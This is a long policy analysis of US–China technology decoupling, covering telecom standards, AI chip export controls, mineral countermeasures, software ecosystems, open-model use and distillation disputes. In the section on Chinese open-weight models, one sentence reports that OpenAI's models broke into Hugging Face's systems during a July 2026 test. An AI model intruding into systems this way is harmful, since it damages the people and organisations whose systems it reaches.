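In November 2003 two Chinese agencies banned the sale, import and production of wireless network equipment that did not follow WAPI. Gao (2008), in *WAPI*, writes that the government treated the encryption method as a state secret and gave it to only eleven Chinese companies. Cromer (2005), in *China's WAPI Policy*, puts the number at two dozen. Under the ban, Gao writes, a foreign manufacturer would have had to make a production agreement with one of these companies, often a competitor, and risk exposing its own designs.

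The agencies gave foreign firms until June 2004 to comply. Intel announced that it had no plans to sell WAPI chips, and the chip maker Broadcom also objected. In March three senior American officials, including Secretary of State Colin Powell, wrote to two Chinese vice-premiers that the policy set a dangerous precedent for using standards as trade barriers. China also lacked a working substitute. Of the Chinese computer makers that applied, only Founder was certified, and Chinese officials told Gao that its equipment was expensive and did not work with existing Wi-Fi.

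The two governments settled in April 2004, before any case reached the World Trade Organization. China agreed to suspend the mandate indefinitely. In return, the United States promised to ease controls on some high-technology exports and to support China's bid for "market economy" status, which would have helped China in trade disputes.

China then asked ISO and IEC to approve WAPI. The proposal was competing with 802.11i, an improved security standard from IEEE, the engineering association behind Wi-Fi. American officials refused visas to three of the five Chinese delegates for the first meeting, in Florida. In early 2005 the Chinese delegation walked out of another meeting, in Frankfurt, after the organisers dropped WAPI from the agenda. China Daily (2005) reported Chinese complaints that "international monopoly forces" had blocked the proposal. When the ballot closed in March 2006, eight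 of the 30 countries voting on WAPI had supported it, while 24 of 31 had voted for 802.11i.

The procedure gave China some grounds for complaint, but WAPI had weaknesses that a fairer process would not have fixed. Its designers had not published the encryption method, so other countries could not rule out a backdoor. Gao considers WAPI technically more advanced than its rivals, but Cromer thought it unclear whether WAPI was more secure. According to IEEE, people worldwide already owned more than 200 million devices that could use 802.11i.

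WAPI survived in a smaller role. From the end of 2005, Chinese government offices had to give priority to domestic technology when buying wireless products. A few years later, regulators began to approve phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI. Manufacturers added WAPI, but most users kept using Wi-Fi.

### TD-SCDMA

China had more success getting international approval for TD-SCDMA, its own 3G standard. The ITU accepted it in May 2000 alongside W-CDMA and the American CDMA2000. Kshetri, Palvia and Dai (2011), in *Chinese institutions and standardization*, trace the government's support back to the original proposal, which a minister and two vice-ministers signed. In 2002 the ministry reserved 155 megahertz of spectrum for TD-SCDMA and 60 for each of its rivals. The technology was less Chinese than officials suggested, because the state-owned firm Datang developed it with Siemens, which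 had invested $1 billion in the project by early 2001.

The Chinese government delayed all 3G licences until January 2009, more than seven years after Japan launched 3G. It then gave China Mobile, by far the largest operator, a licence for TD-SCDMA. China Unicom received one for W-CDMA, and China Telecom received one for CDMA2000. In 2008 customers could choose from about 100 TD-SCDMA handsets, compared with more than 650 for W-CDMA a year earlier.

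China Mobile invested an estimated 200 billion yuan (about $32 billion) in TD-SCDMA, including marketing and handset promotion, according to Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014). The company would have needed a 3G network anyway, so the cost of using a separate standard was only what it would have saved with W-CDMA, plus any losses to China Mobile from losing customers and to the country from waiting.

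By December 2013 the network had 191.6 million users, a quarter of China Mobile's customers, according to Marbridge Consulting's *China's Telcos Announce December 2013 Subscriber Totals* (2014). This total overstates the standard's appeal. *China Mobile Pays a Price for Being First* reported that in late 2011 the company had 40 per cent of China's 3G connections and each rival had about 30 per cent, although China Mobile was far larger than either. Many of its 3G customers were using fixed-line handsets, which brought in little data revenue.

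Hardly any foreign operators built TD-SCDMA networks. *TD-SCDMA, LTE-TDD, and China Mobile* (2021) attributes the failure to heavy government direction and poor coordination among suppliers. Kinney reported in *RIP* that China Mobile decided in late 2014 to stop expanding its TD-SCDMA network and phase it out.

For 4G, China Mobile used TD-LTE. Like the earlier TD-SCDMA, it sends and receives on the same frequency by taking turns, while most networks use separate frequencies. *A Comprehensive Survey of TDD-Based Mobile Communication Systems*, by Chen, Sun and colleagues, several of them engineers at Datang, traces the technical path from TD-SCDMA to TD-LTE. China Mobile could also reuse some of its equipment. It expected to upgrade half of its 250,000 TD-SCDMA base stations, according to Fierce Wireless' *Maravedis*.

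This time the technology was one version of a worldwide standard, LTE, so chip makers could support it alongside the other version at little extra cost. China Mobile also recruited foreign operators early. TeleGeography's *4G Breaks Through That Great Chinese Wall* counts 124 operators in its TD-LTE alliance by July 2016, including India's largest. China Mobile's *Annual Report 2014* records more than 90 million 4G customers a year after the company received its licence. Chinese engineers could use their experience from TD-SCDMA in 4G. It is hard to say whether that experience justified the expense of TD-SCDMA, because firms such as Huawei were also learning from the foreign 3G networks they built.

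### One 5G standard, separate suppliers

For 5G, companies from China, Europe, the United States, Japan, South Korea and India wrote a single standard through 3GPP, a partnership of regional standards bodies that dates from 1998. They finished the first full version in June 2018. They had to compromise on details such as the error-correction codes, which let a phone recover a damaged signal. They chose a code that Qualcomm and others favoured for data and one that Huawei favoured for control messages.

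Two months after the standard was complete, Australia barred Huawei and ZTE, China's two main equipment makers, from its 5G networks, and the United States restricted exports to Huawei in 2019. In July 2020 Britain told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of that year and to remove what they had by 2027. These governments worried about who would control and update the equipment. A supplier that follows a radio standard perfectly can still be pressured by its own government.

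Sweden excluded Huawei from its 5G networks in October 2020. The following year, the Swedish firm Ericsson won about 2 per cent of the work in a large Chinese 5G contract, down from about 11 per cent in the previous round.

The common standard made these exclusions cheaper because an operator could replace Huawei's masts with Ericsson's while its customers kept their phones. Even so, the British government told Parliament that its measures would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. American regulators estimated that replacing Chinese equipment, mostly in small rural networks, would cost about $5 billion. Replacement was expensive partly because some connections inside a network worked well only between products from the same supplier, so removing Huawei's 5G equipment could mean replacing its 4G equipment too.

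The US government also found that its restrictions could damage the standard. After it limited dealings with Huawei, some American engineers were unsure whether they could discuss technology with Huawei's staff at standards meetings. In June 2020 the Commerce Department changed its rules to let them do so without a licence.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who wanted separation | What sustained or ended it | Main costs |
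|---|---|---|---|
| SECAM, from the 1960s | The French government and manufacturers | Dual-standard sets made it tolerable; digital television replaced it | Programme conversion and weak French exports |
| American second-generation networks, 1990s | Nobody in particular; operators chose their own systems | Separate networks persisted until 4G | Duplicated networks; phones tied to one operator |
| PDC, 1993–2012 | NTT and its suppliers | A large home market sustained it; 3G replaced it | Japanese manufacturers lost ground abroad |
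| WAPI mandate, 2003–2004 | Chinese ministries and selected firms | American pressure and a lack of usable products ended it | Mostly diplomatic; firms spent money preparing |
| TD-SCDMA, 2009–2014 | The Chinese government and Datang | State licensing sustained it; 4G replaced it | Part of 200 billion yuan, and years of delay |
| 5G, from 2018 | Governments that distrusted foreign suppliers | The standard stayed common while suppliers separated | Billions of dollars to replace equipment |

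In several of these cases, the split ended when a new generation of technology arrived and everyone had to buy new equipment anyway, which fits economists' account of switching costs.

Six cases are too few to support a general rule, and historians remember them because the disputes were dramatic. Hundreds of standards became international without any argument, and many national ones disappeared before anyone wrote about them. Including them would probably make both agreement and failure look more common. The cases are also connected. The Chinese officials who planned TD-SCDMA had seen what GSM did for European firms, and China Mobile changed its approach to 4G because of TD-SCDMA.

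AI models also don't need to be as compatible with one another as phones do, and a software company can often switch models by changing a small part of its code. Separate AI models should therefore burden users less than separate phone networks did, and protect domestic producers less. Chips and the software written for them are more like the earlier divided standards.

Safety rules differ from radio standards in who pushes to change them. When a country has its own radio standard, travellers whose phones do not work and manufacturers who cannot export soon complain. If it has its own rule for testing AI models, most users will never notice, and the pressure to change it will come mainly from developers who have to run the extra tests.

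## Trade and production data on chips and materials

In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators (the processors that data centres use to train and run models) to China, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from more than 300,000. According to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), which uses figures from the market research firm IDC, four other Chinese suppliers had another 19 per cent combined. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) quotes an interview in which Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, put the company's share before the US export controls at about 95 per cent. Huang opposed the controls and had a reason to choose a dramatic figure, but Nvidia's share has clearly fallen.

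### How controls and self-reliance reinforce each other

Suppose an American rule stops a Chinese cloud company from buying the accelerator it prefers. The company buys a domestic one, probably reluctantly, and its engineers rewrite their code for it and report faults to the maker. The maker sells more chips, so it can spread its design costs over more units and pay for a better successor. Because its orders would fall if the American chip came back, the maker has a reason to ask the government to keep that chip out, and officials who have subsidised the maker have a reason to agree. China then limits purchases of foreign chips, which cuts their supply again.

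*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study from the research firm Rhodium Group (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), describes how US restrictions on sales to Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes flash storage chips, badly hurt the company in 2022. YMTC turned to Chinese toolmakers, which now reportedly supply more than half of its equipment, and by early 2026 it had 13 per cent of the world market. In the seven quarters after mid-2024, sales in China by the five leading foreign equipment firms shrank by 3 per cent a year, while those of the top five Chinese firms grew by 36 per cent a year.

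The cycle depends on buyers having an alternative. Chinese firms could already make the good etching and deposition tools that flash storage needs, and flash requires relatively little of the advanced lithography they could not make. Replacement has been partial in accelerators, where the IDC figures imply that Nvidia's half-year shipments fell by about 530,000 while Huawei's rose by at most 270,000.

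### The American controls, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses sensitive exports, issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips, as *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* explains. Many of the restrictions also apply to products made abroad with American technology, so the United States can stop a Taiwanese factory from supplying a Chinese customer.

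Nvidia responded with slower versions of its chips that fell just under the limits. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. In December 2024 the agency added 140 organisations to its Entity List, a list of organisations that can receive American goods only under licence. Friedman and O'Casey (2024) note in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* that the agency also restricted high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory that sits beside an accelerator and supplies it with data.

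Policy then became less consistent. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced it. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. It also suspended a rule covering affiliates of listed companies for a year, until 9 November 2026. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, including Nvidia's much faster H200. Under one of the conditions published in the Federal Register, a seller's shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half its shipments to American customers.

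The United States next tightened its controls on 16 November 2026, as President Trump set off for Asia to meet President Xi in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A data centre in a third country now needs a licence for advanced American chips if it supplies "significant volumes" of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is American-owned and the exporter reports the sale. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

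The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the planned meeting. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story, linked the rule to reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, reports that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said at the end of November that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

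### China's countermeasures

China now restricts purchases of chips that the United States allows companies to sell there. Its regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, and by the time Trump agreed to H200 sales, the Chinese government was promoting domestic alternatives. Chinese companies need their own government's approval to import Nvidia chips that comply with US rules, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). The fall in Nvidia's 2026 shipments therefore reflects decisions by both governments, and the data do not show how much each contributed.

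China's national chip fund supports domestic suppliers, and Goujon and colleagues put its third round at $47.5 billion. The suppliers also receive local subsidies and orders from state-backed data centres.

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of minerals. It is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials, and it produces about 79 per cent of the world's germanium, which is used in the cores of optical fibre. It began requiring export licences for germanium and gallium in 2023. In October 2025 it announced a much broader rule for dysprosium and terbium, two rare earths that nearly all high-performance magnets contain. Under the rule, a company anywhere in the world would need a Chinese licence to sell a magnet, or a product containing one, if Chinese dysprosium or terbium made up at least 0.1 per cent of it. Goujon and colleagues doubt that China could enforce this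 at scale, but think the threat of selective enforcement might be enough.

China postponed its magnet rule for a year under a trade truce. That year was running out when the new US chip restrictions arrived, and *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that China promised "necessary measures" in reply. *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman complaining of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". China's magnet rule would also apply abroad, since it too would regulate sales between foreign companies.

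These controls have also prompted a search for substitutes. In 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price. But a new rare earth mine outside China takes about eight years on average to open, according to the International Energy Agency, so China will probably keep most of this leverage until at least 2030.

### What Chinese factories can make

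Huawei's main accelerator in 2025, the Ascend 910C, is capable but uses a lot of electricity. Goujon and colleagues cite an estimate that a large 910C system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same computing power. China can meet this extra demand at home. They project that by 2030 China will have enough spare electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres, equivalent to about 110 gigawatts after allowing for less efficient chips. The higher energy use makes Huawei's product hard to sell in countries with little spare power.

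IDC's market shares count units, but accelerators vary widely in speed. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC did not break down Nvidia's 34 per cent by product or say whether it included the advanced B200 and B300. On commonly cited specifications, an H200's peak speed is nearly seven times an H20's. If all of Huawei's chips were 910Cs and all of Nvidia's were H20s, Huawei would have supplied more than four times as much peak computing power as Nvidia. If Nvidia's were all H200s instead, Nvidia would have supplied about one and a half times as much as Huawei.

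Future output depends first on the supply of logic dies, the silicon that does the calculating. Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC make them with a 7-nanometre process, a generation that TSMC introduced in 2018. Goujon and colleagues' estimates of output for 2027 depend on two unknowns, the share of 7-nanometre capacity that goes to Ascend chips and the yield, or proportion of dies that work. With a quarter of capacity and the most pessimistic yield, China could make enough dies for about 1.2 million Ascend chips. With half of capacity and a 50 per cent yield, it could make enough for more than 6 million. Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the four quarters to late 2025 and has expanded since.

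Even the high estimate covers only the dies, and each accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory. China has relied partly on stocks of foreign parts. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had unknowingly made more than two million Ascend dies for Huawei through intermediaries. A chip that IDC counts as Chinese may therefore contain a Taiwanese die and Korean memory.

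| Input | Main foreign suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography | ASML | No commercial substitute; Reuters reported a prototype in December 2025 that had not yet made working chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (about 85 per cent), Micron (15 per cent) | CXMT aimed to mass-produce an older generation, HBM3, in 2026 |
| Chip design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Domestic tools cover part of the process, mainly for older chips |
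| Etching and deposition tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Naura and AMEC are growing fast |

Foreign firms still have about three quarters of China's chipmaking equipment market, and their machines need spare parts and regular servicing. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress in 2026, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop providing both for the most sensitive tools. Losing parts and servicing could hurt Chinese output sooner than a ban on new machines, because it would affect factories that are already running.

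### DeepSeek V4 on Chinese chips

When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, Huawei announced that its Ascend processors could run it. This was good evidence that Chinese hardware can serve a strong model to customers. However, V4 Pro, the larger version, came below the leading American models and several Chinese ones in the ranking that Goujon and colleagues reproduced in August.

Switching to a new chip is easier for running a model than for training one. A trained model answers a question using fixed parameters and a modest group of processors, and if a chip fails, the operator can send the request elsewhere. In training, thousands of processors exchange results at every step for weeks, so a slow connection delays all of them and a small numerical error can spoil the run. Training also requires the chip maker's software to handle many more kinds of calculation.

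DeepSeek has not fully disclosed the hardware it used to train V4. A US official told Reuters in February 2026 that the company had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China. The Financial Times had reported in 2025 that DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Ascend chips, met persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia. Neither report proves which chips DeepSeek used for V4, but together they make training entirely on Chinese chips look unlikely.

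Large-scale training on Chinese chips is possible. Huawei's own researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend processors. Huawei could assign the chip's designers to any problem, which an ordinary customer cannot do. Nvidia still dominated frontier training in China in July 2026, although domestic chips had passed half of the country's AI chip market, according to the industry newspaper DIGITIMES (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

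### Rhodium's comparison, layer by layer

Goujon and colleagues compare China with a bloc they call the G7+: the G7 countries, the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. For most products, they convert each side's share of world production, measured by factory location where possible, to a score from 0 (dependent) to 4 (dominant). A 98 per cent share of ion implantation tools, for instance, becomes 3.9. They then average the product scores within each group, and the group scores within each layer. For AI models they use test results and downloads, because reliable market shares do not exist.

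The table also gives their scores in two scenarios for 2035, one in which the G7+ countries coordinate their policies and one in which they fall out.

| Layer | G7+ / China, 2026 | 2035, coordinated | 2035, divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | 0.3 / 3.0 | 1.3 / 2.5 | 0.3 / 3.0 |
| Energy | 1.3 / 1.6 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 0.8 / 2.6 |
| Semiconductors | 3.2 / 0.6 | 3.2 / 0.6 | 2.2 / 1.8 |
| Cloud | 3.1 / 0.9 | 3.4 / 0.6 | 2.6 / 1.4 |
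| AI models | 2.7 / 2.7 | 3.4 / 1.8 | 2.7 / 3.1 |
| Networks | 2.3 / 1.7 | 2.6 / 1.4 | 1.7 / 2.3 |
| Connected devices | 1.2 / 2.6 | 1.7 / 1.9 | 0.7 / 2.8 |
| Applications | 3.1 / 0.8 | 3.5 / 0.5 | 2.6 / 1.3 |

The bloc's lead in semiconductors comes mostly from America's allies. The United States alone scores 0.7, barely above China, and the other members score 2.5. American controls on chipmaking therefore need cooperation from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whether they give it willingly or under pressure.

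Average scores are a poor guide to chokepoints. Lithography is one of ten categories in the equipment score, but a factory cannot make chips without it, however good its cleaning machines are. The semiconductor score also gives older chips the same weight as the most advanced ones. China produced 40 per cent of the world's older chips in 2025, which raises its average but does not help it train AI models.

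The scenarios for 2035 depend mainly on market size. In the coordinated scenario, G7+ countries keep Chinese chips and network equipment out of their markets. Chinese factories lose export orders and cut investment, so domestic toolmakers have fewer customers to learn from. In the divided scenario, Washington relaxes its controls in return for minerals, and foreign firms gain some sales in China before local rivals displace them. China's share of world capacity at 7 nanometres and below rises from 7 to 25 per cent.

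These are assumptions, which Goujon and colleagues chose partly to argue for an alliance, so the scores cannot show that relaxed controls would help China. The study is also inconsistent about lithography, the most important tool. In the main text, China achieves the most advanced kind by 2035 in the divided future, but in an appendix China is still held back by the lack of it.

### Four measures of decoupling

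China supplied about 22 per cent of US goods imports in 2017 and about 13 per cent in 2024. Some of the missing trade now passes through other countries. For example, a Vietnamese factory may assemble Chinese parts and export the product as Vietnamese. The two governments' records also disagree. The economists Hunter Clark and Anna Wong found that American data showed the US trade deficit with China shrinking after the 2018 tariffs while Chinese data showed it growing, partly because importers under-reported goods to avoid the tariffs.

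The country billed for chips may not be the country that receives them. Nvidia attributed about 18 per cent of its revenue in fiscal 2025 to Singapore because it billed customers there, but it sent less than 2 per cent of its shipments there. Since 2024, investigators have been examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, diverted chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

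The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If smuggling continued at the middle rate in 2026 and IDC counted none of those chips, Nvidia's share of units would rise only from 34 per cent to about 36. But smugglers prefer the best chips, and the 70,000 they would bring in over six months at that rate could be enough to train several leading models. Rented computing is a bigger omission from the data, because a Chinese developer can train on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing anything.

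Licence denials measure policy more directly, but a low count can reflect very strict rules, because most exporters do not apply under a presumption of denial. When BIS moved to case-by-case review in January 2026, applications and denials could both have risen even as the policy became less strict. American licence records also omit sales that Beijing blocks.

Patent citations show whether American and Chinese inventors build on each other's work. Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei used them to measure separation and dependence, and found that the two countries' technologies grew more integrated through the first two decades of this century. China's dependence on American technology rose in the first decade and fell in the second, so a country can become less dependent without separating. Citation data lag, since patents typically take 18 months to appear and years to be cited. Inventors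 may also keep citing foreign work even when they cannot buy the products based on it.

Investment responds much faster. Chinese direct investment in the United States fell from about $46 billion in 2016 to about $5 billion in 2018, according to Rhodium. Part of that drop came from China's limits on money leaving the country, which had little to do with technology. Investors can also hide the origin of their money by routing it through Hong Kong or the Cayman Islands.

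None of these measures shows what matters most for AI, which is how much computing power a country's developers can use, wherever the chips are, and which government could cut off their access.

### Do controls speed up independence or preserve a lead?

Huang argued that the controls handed a $50 billion market to Huawei. The shipment figures, the growth of Chinese toolmakers and YMTC's recovery partly support him. China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and set up the first round of its national chip fund in 2014. But its internet companies kept buying Nvidia's products because they were better. The controls gave those companies a commercial reason to buy Chinese chips, as the government had been asking them to do.

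Supporters of the controls can point to the gap in computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in April 2025 and China 15 per cent. American companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. The spending gap partly reflects American firms' ability to raise more money, but Chinese developers blame a shortage of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the largest American models used 800 billion parameters at a time, compared with tens of billions for Chinese models, and that Chinese developers were far from being able to train a model of that size. Goujon and colleagues add that Huawei's attempts to export small numbers of Ascend chips have come to little under American pressure.

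The American lead over China is smaller in models than in hardware. Chinese models have trailed American ones by three to fourteen months since 2023, despite a tenfold difference in spending. Efficient design, rented and smuggled chips, and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) help explain why the gap is this small. If the November 2026 rule closes off most of the rented computing, Chinese developers' progress over the next year or two should show how much they relied on it.

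The January 2026 relaxation of US export controls tested the opposite claim, that Chinese buyers would return to Nvidia if Washington let them. They did not return in large numbers, which is what the theory of lock-in predicts. But Beijing was restricting imports at the same time, so the result is better evidence of the Chinese government's preferences than of Alibaba's or Tencent's.

Export controls have probably hastened China's switch to domestic suppliers in flash storage, etching tools and accelerators for running AI models, where Chinese firms already had usable products. In lithography and high-bandwidth memory, the controls have so far mainly held China back. That may change first in memory. If CXMT can make high-bandwidth memory in volume, Huawei's output will depend mostly on how many working dies SMIC can produce, and the United States will have lost one of its most effective controls.

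## Use data on software, models and agent protocols

In early December 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The software also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Chinese data centres are moving away from American hardware, but programs and models still pass between the Chinese and American ecosystems.

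The consultancy BCG argued in June 2026 that the American and Chinese stacks were "increasingly incompatible", and that company leaders and policymakers might soon have to choose sides. BCG sells advice to companies facing this choice. Its analysis relies on 19 indicators of national strength, such as venture capital, patents and electricity prices, none of which measures whether American and Chinese products work together. Data on what developers and users do provide better evidence.

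### What ties a programmer to a chip

Most AI developers write in PyTorch and rarely write instructions for a processor directly. PyTorch breaks a program into standard operations, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, and sends each one to a kernel, a small routine tuned for one kind of chip. Nvidia supplies its kernels through CUDA, and Huawei through CANN. Nvidia gives CUDA away and makes its money on the chips, at margins of 70 to 80 per cent according to *Stack battles* (2026), an analysis from the Brussels think tank Bruegel.

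Programmers stay with CUDA largely because of work they have already done. A company that wants more speed than the standard kernels offer writes its own, and almost twenty years of such work has produced large libraries that others reuse. To move to Ascend, the company must find or write a replacement for each custom kernel, then check that the model still gives the right answers at an acceptable speed. Bruegel adds that Chinese developers report serious usability problems with CANN, though the news story it cites dates from 2024.

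Huawei opened CANN's code to outside developers in August 2025. It also offers a plug-in, torch_npu, that lets standard PyTorch code run on Ascend. Bruegel thinks this lowers the largest barrier to switching, but BCG writes that most commercial AI code would need rewriting. The two may have different programs in mind. A student's model built from standard operations may need only small changes, but a company serving millions of users has usually written custom kernels, which the plug-in cannot convert.

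The most direct adapter would be software that translates finished CUDA programs. Design & Reuse, a semiconductor trade site, reported in 2025 that Nvidia's licence forbids developers from using such software to run CUDA on other companies' chips. Huawei has imitated CUDA instead. Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 950PR just won over Chinese customers by mimicking CUDA* describes a new version of CANN that organises calculations much as CUDA does, so programmers can replace CUDA code almost piece by piece.

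DeepSeek uses TileLang, an open-source language that can produce kernels for either Nvidia's or Huawei's chips. In September 2026 it released programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips, developed with Huawei's help. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes DeepSeek's view that TileLang is simpler to program than CUDA. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件*, reports that the tools match DeepSeek's earlier Nvidia tools one for one, and that every TileLang kernel the company uses in training now has a fast Ascend version. If other developers can repeat this, they could write most of their code once and choose a chip later. But DeepSeek was describing its own work, and few customers will get as much help from Huawei's engineers.

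CANN still has a small following. *华为：昇腾已跨过生态拐点 有能力有机会构建AI新生态* (财联社, 2026) reports Huawei's statement that its open-source community had more than 5,200 monthly active users. Nvidia claims millions of CUDA developers. The two companies count different things, since someone can register as a developer and never return, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Chinese companies are also investing more in PyTorch, although Huawei and Baidu each have their own framework. In September 2026 Alibaba Cloud and the chip designer Cambricon joined the foundation that runs PyTorch, and each received a seat on its governing board. More than 250 Chinese organisations contribute to the foundation's projects, according to PyTorch Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026). The US government could make this cooperation harder. In 2024 the Linux project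 removed about a dozen Russian programmers from its list of maintainers because of sanctions, although anyone in Russia could still download the code.

### Chinese models abroad and American models in China

Developers download open-weight models mainly from Hugging Face, an American platform. Goujon and colleagues found that Chinese developers' models accounted for 41 per cent of its downloads in 2025, or about 2.2 billion, while American models accounted for 31 per cent, or 1.6 billion. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for more than 1.4 billion of the Chinese downloads. Without Qwen, the Chinese total would have been about half the American one.

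These figures classify models by the developer's home country and do not show where the downloaders were. Most downloaders were probably outside China, which has blocked Hugging Face's website since 2023, though some Chinese users reach the files through mirror sites. Downloads are also only a rough measure of use, because an automated test may download the same model hundreds of times, while a company can download it once and serve a million customers.

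Traffic data give a lower share. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, reported that Chinese open-weight models handled about 13 per cent of its traffic on average in the year to November 2025, and nearly 30 per cent in some weeks. Its customers are mostly developers who like to compare models, so they probably try new ones sooner than a bank or hospital would.

Price is one attraction of Chinese open-weight models. BCG put the cost of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at $1.71 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) in May 2026, compared with $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending, partly by sending its engineers' routine requests to these models. Hugging Face used a Chinese model for a different reason. When OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test in July 2026, safety rules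 stopped commercial models from helping with the defence, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

China also has more developers publishing large open models. Jernite, Chen and colleagues, in *China's AI Policies*, count 15 Chinese organisations that have released an original open model with at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025, compared with four in the United States and eight elsewhere. The strongest American models are closed, so this count doesn't show which country has the best technology. Chinese developers may publish less in future. Goujon and colleagues note that open models bring in little revenue, and some Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

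Much less is known about the use of American models in China. OpenAI cut off access to its programming interface from China in 2024, and Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies from its services in 2025. China requires public AI services to register, and it has not approved ChatGPT or Claude. Apple works with Alibaba in China and OpenAI elsewhere. Some people reach American models through resellers or private networks, but there is no reliable count of them. The best evidence comes from Chinese researchers' papers.

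### Distillation as a flow between ecosystems

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the useful answers and trains a "student" model on them. This doesn't require access to the teacher's parameters. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story from November, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

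Distillation is common and legal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called these campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies believed the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

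Chinese officials have responded to accusations of distillation in more than one way. In July, a Chinese Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). At talks in Chengdu the same month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November. They were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment. Two days after the September advisory, China called the allegations unfounded and threatened to retaliate against any measures based on them, according to MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026).

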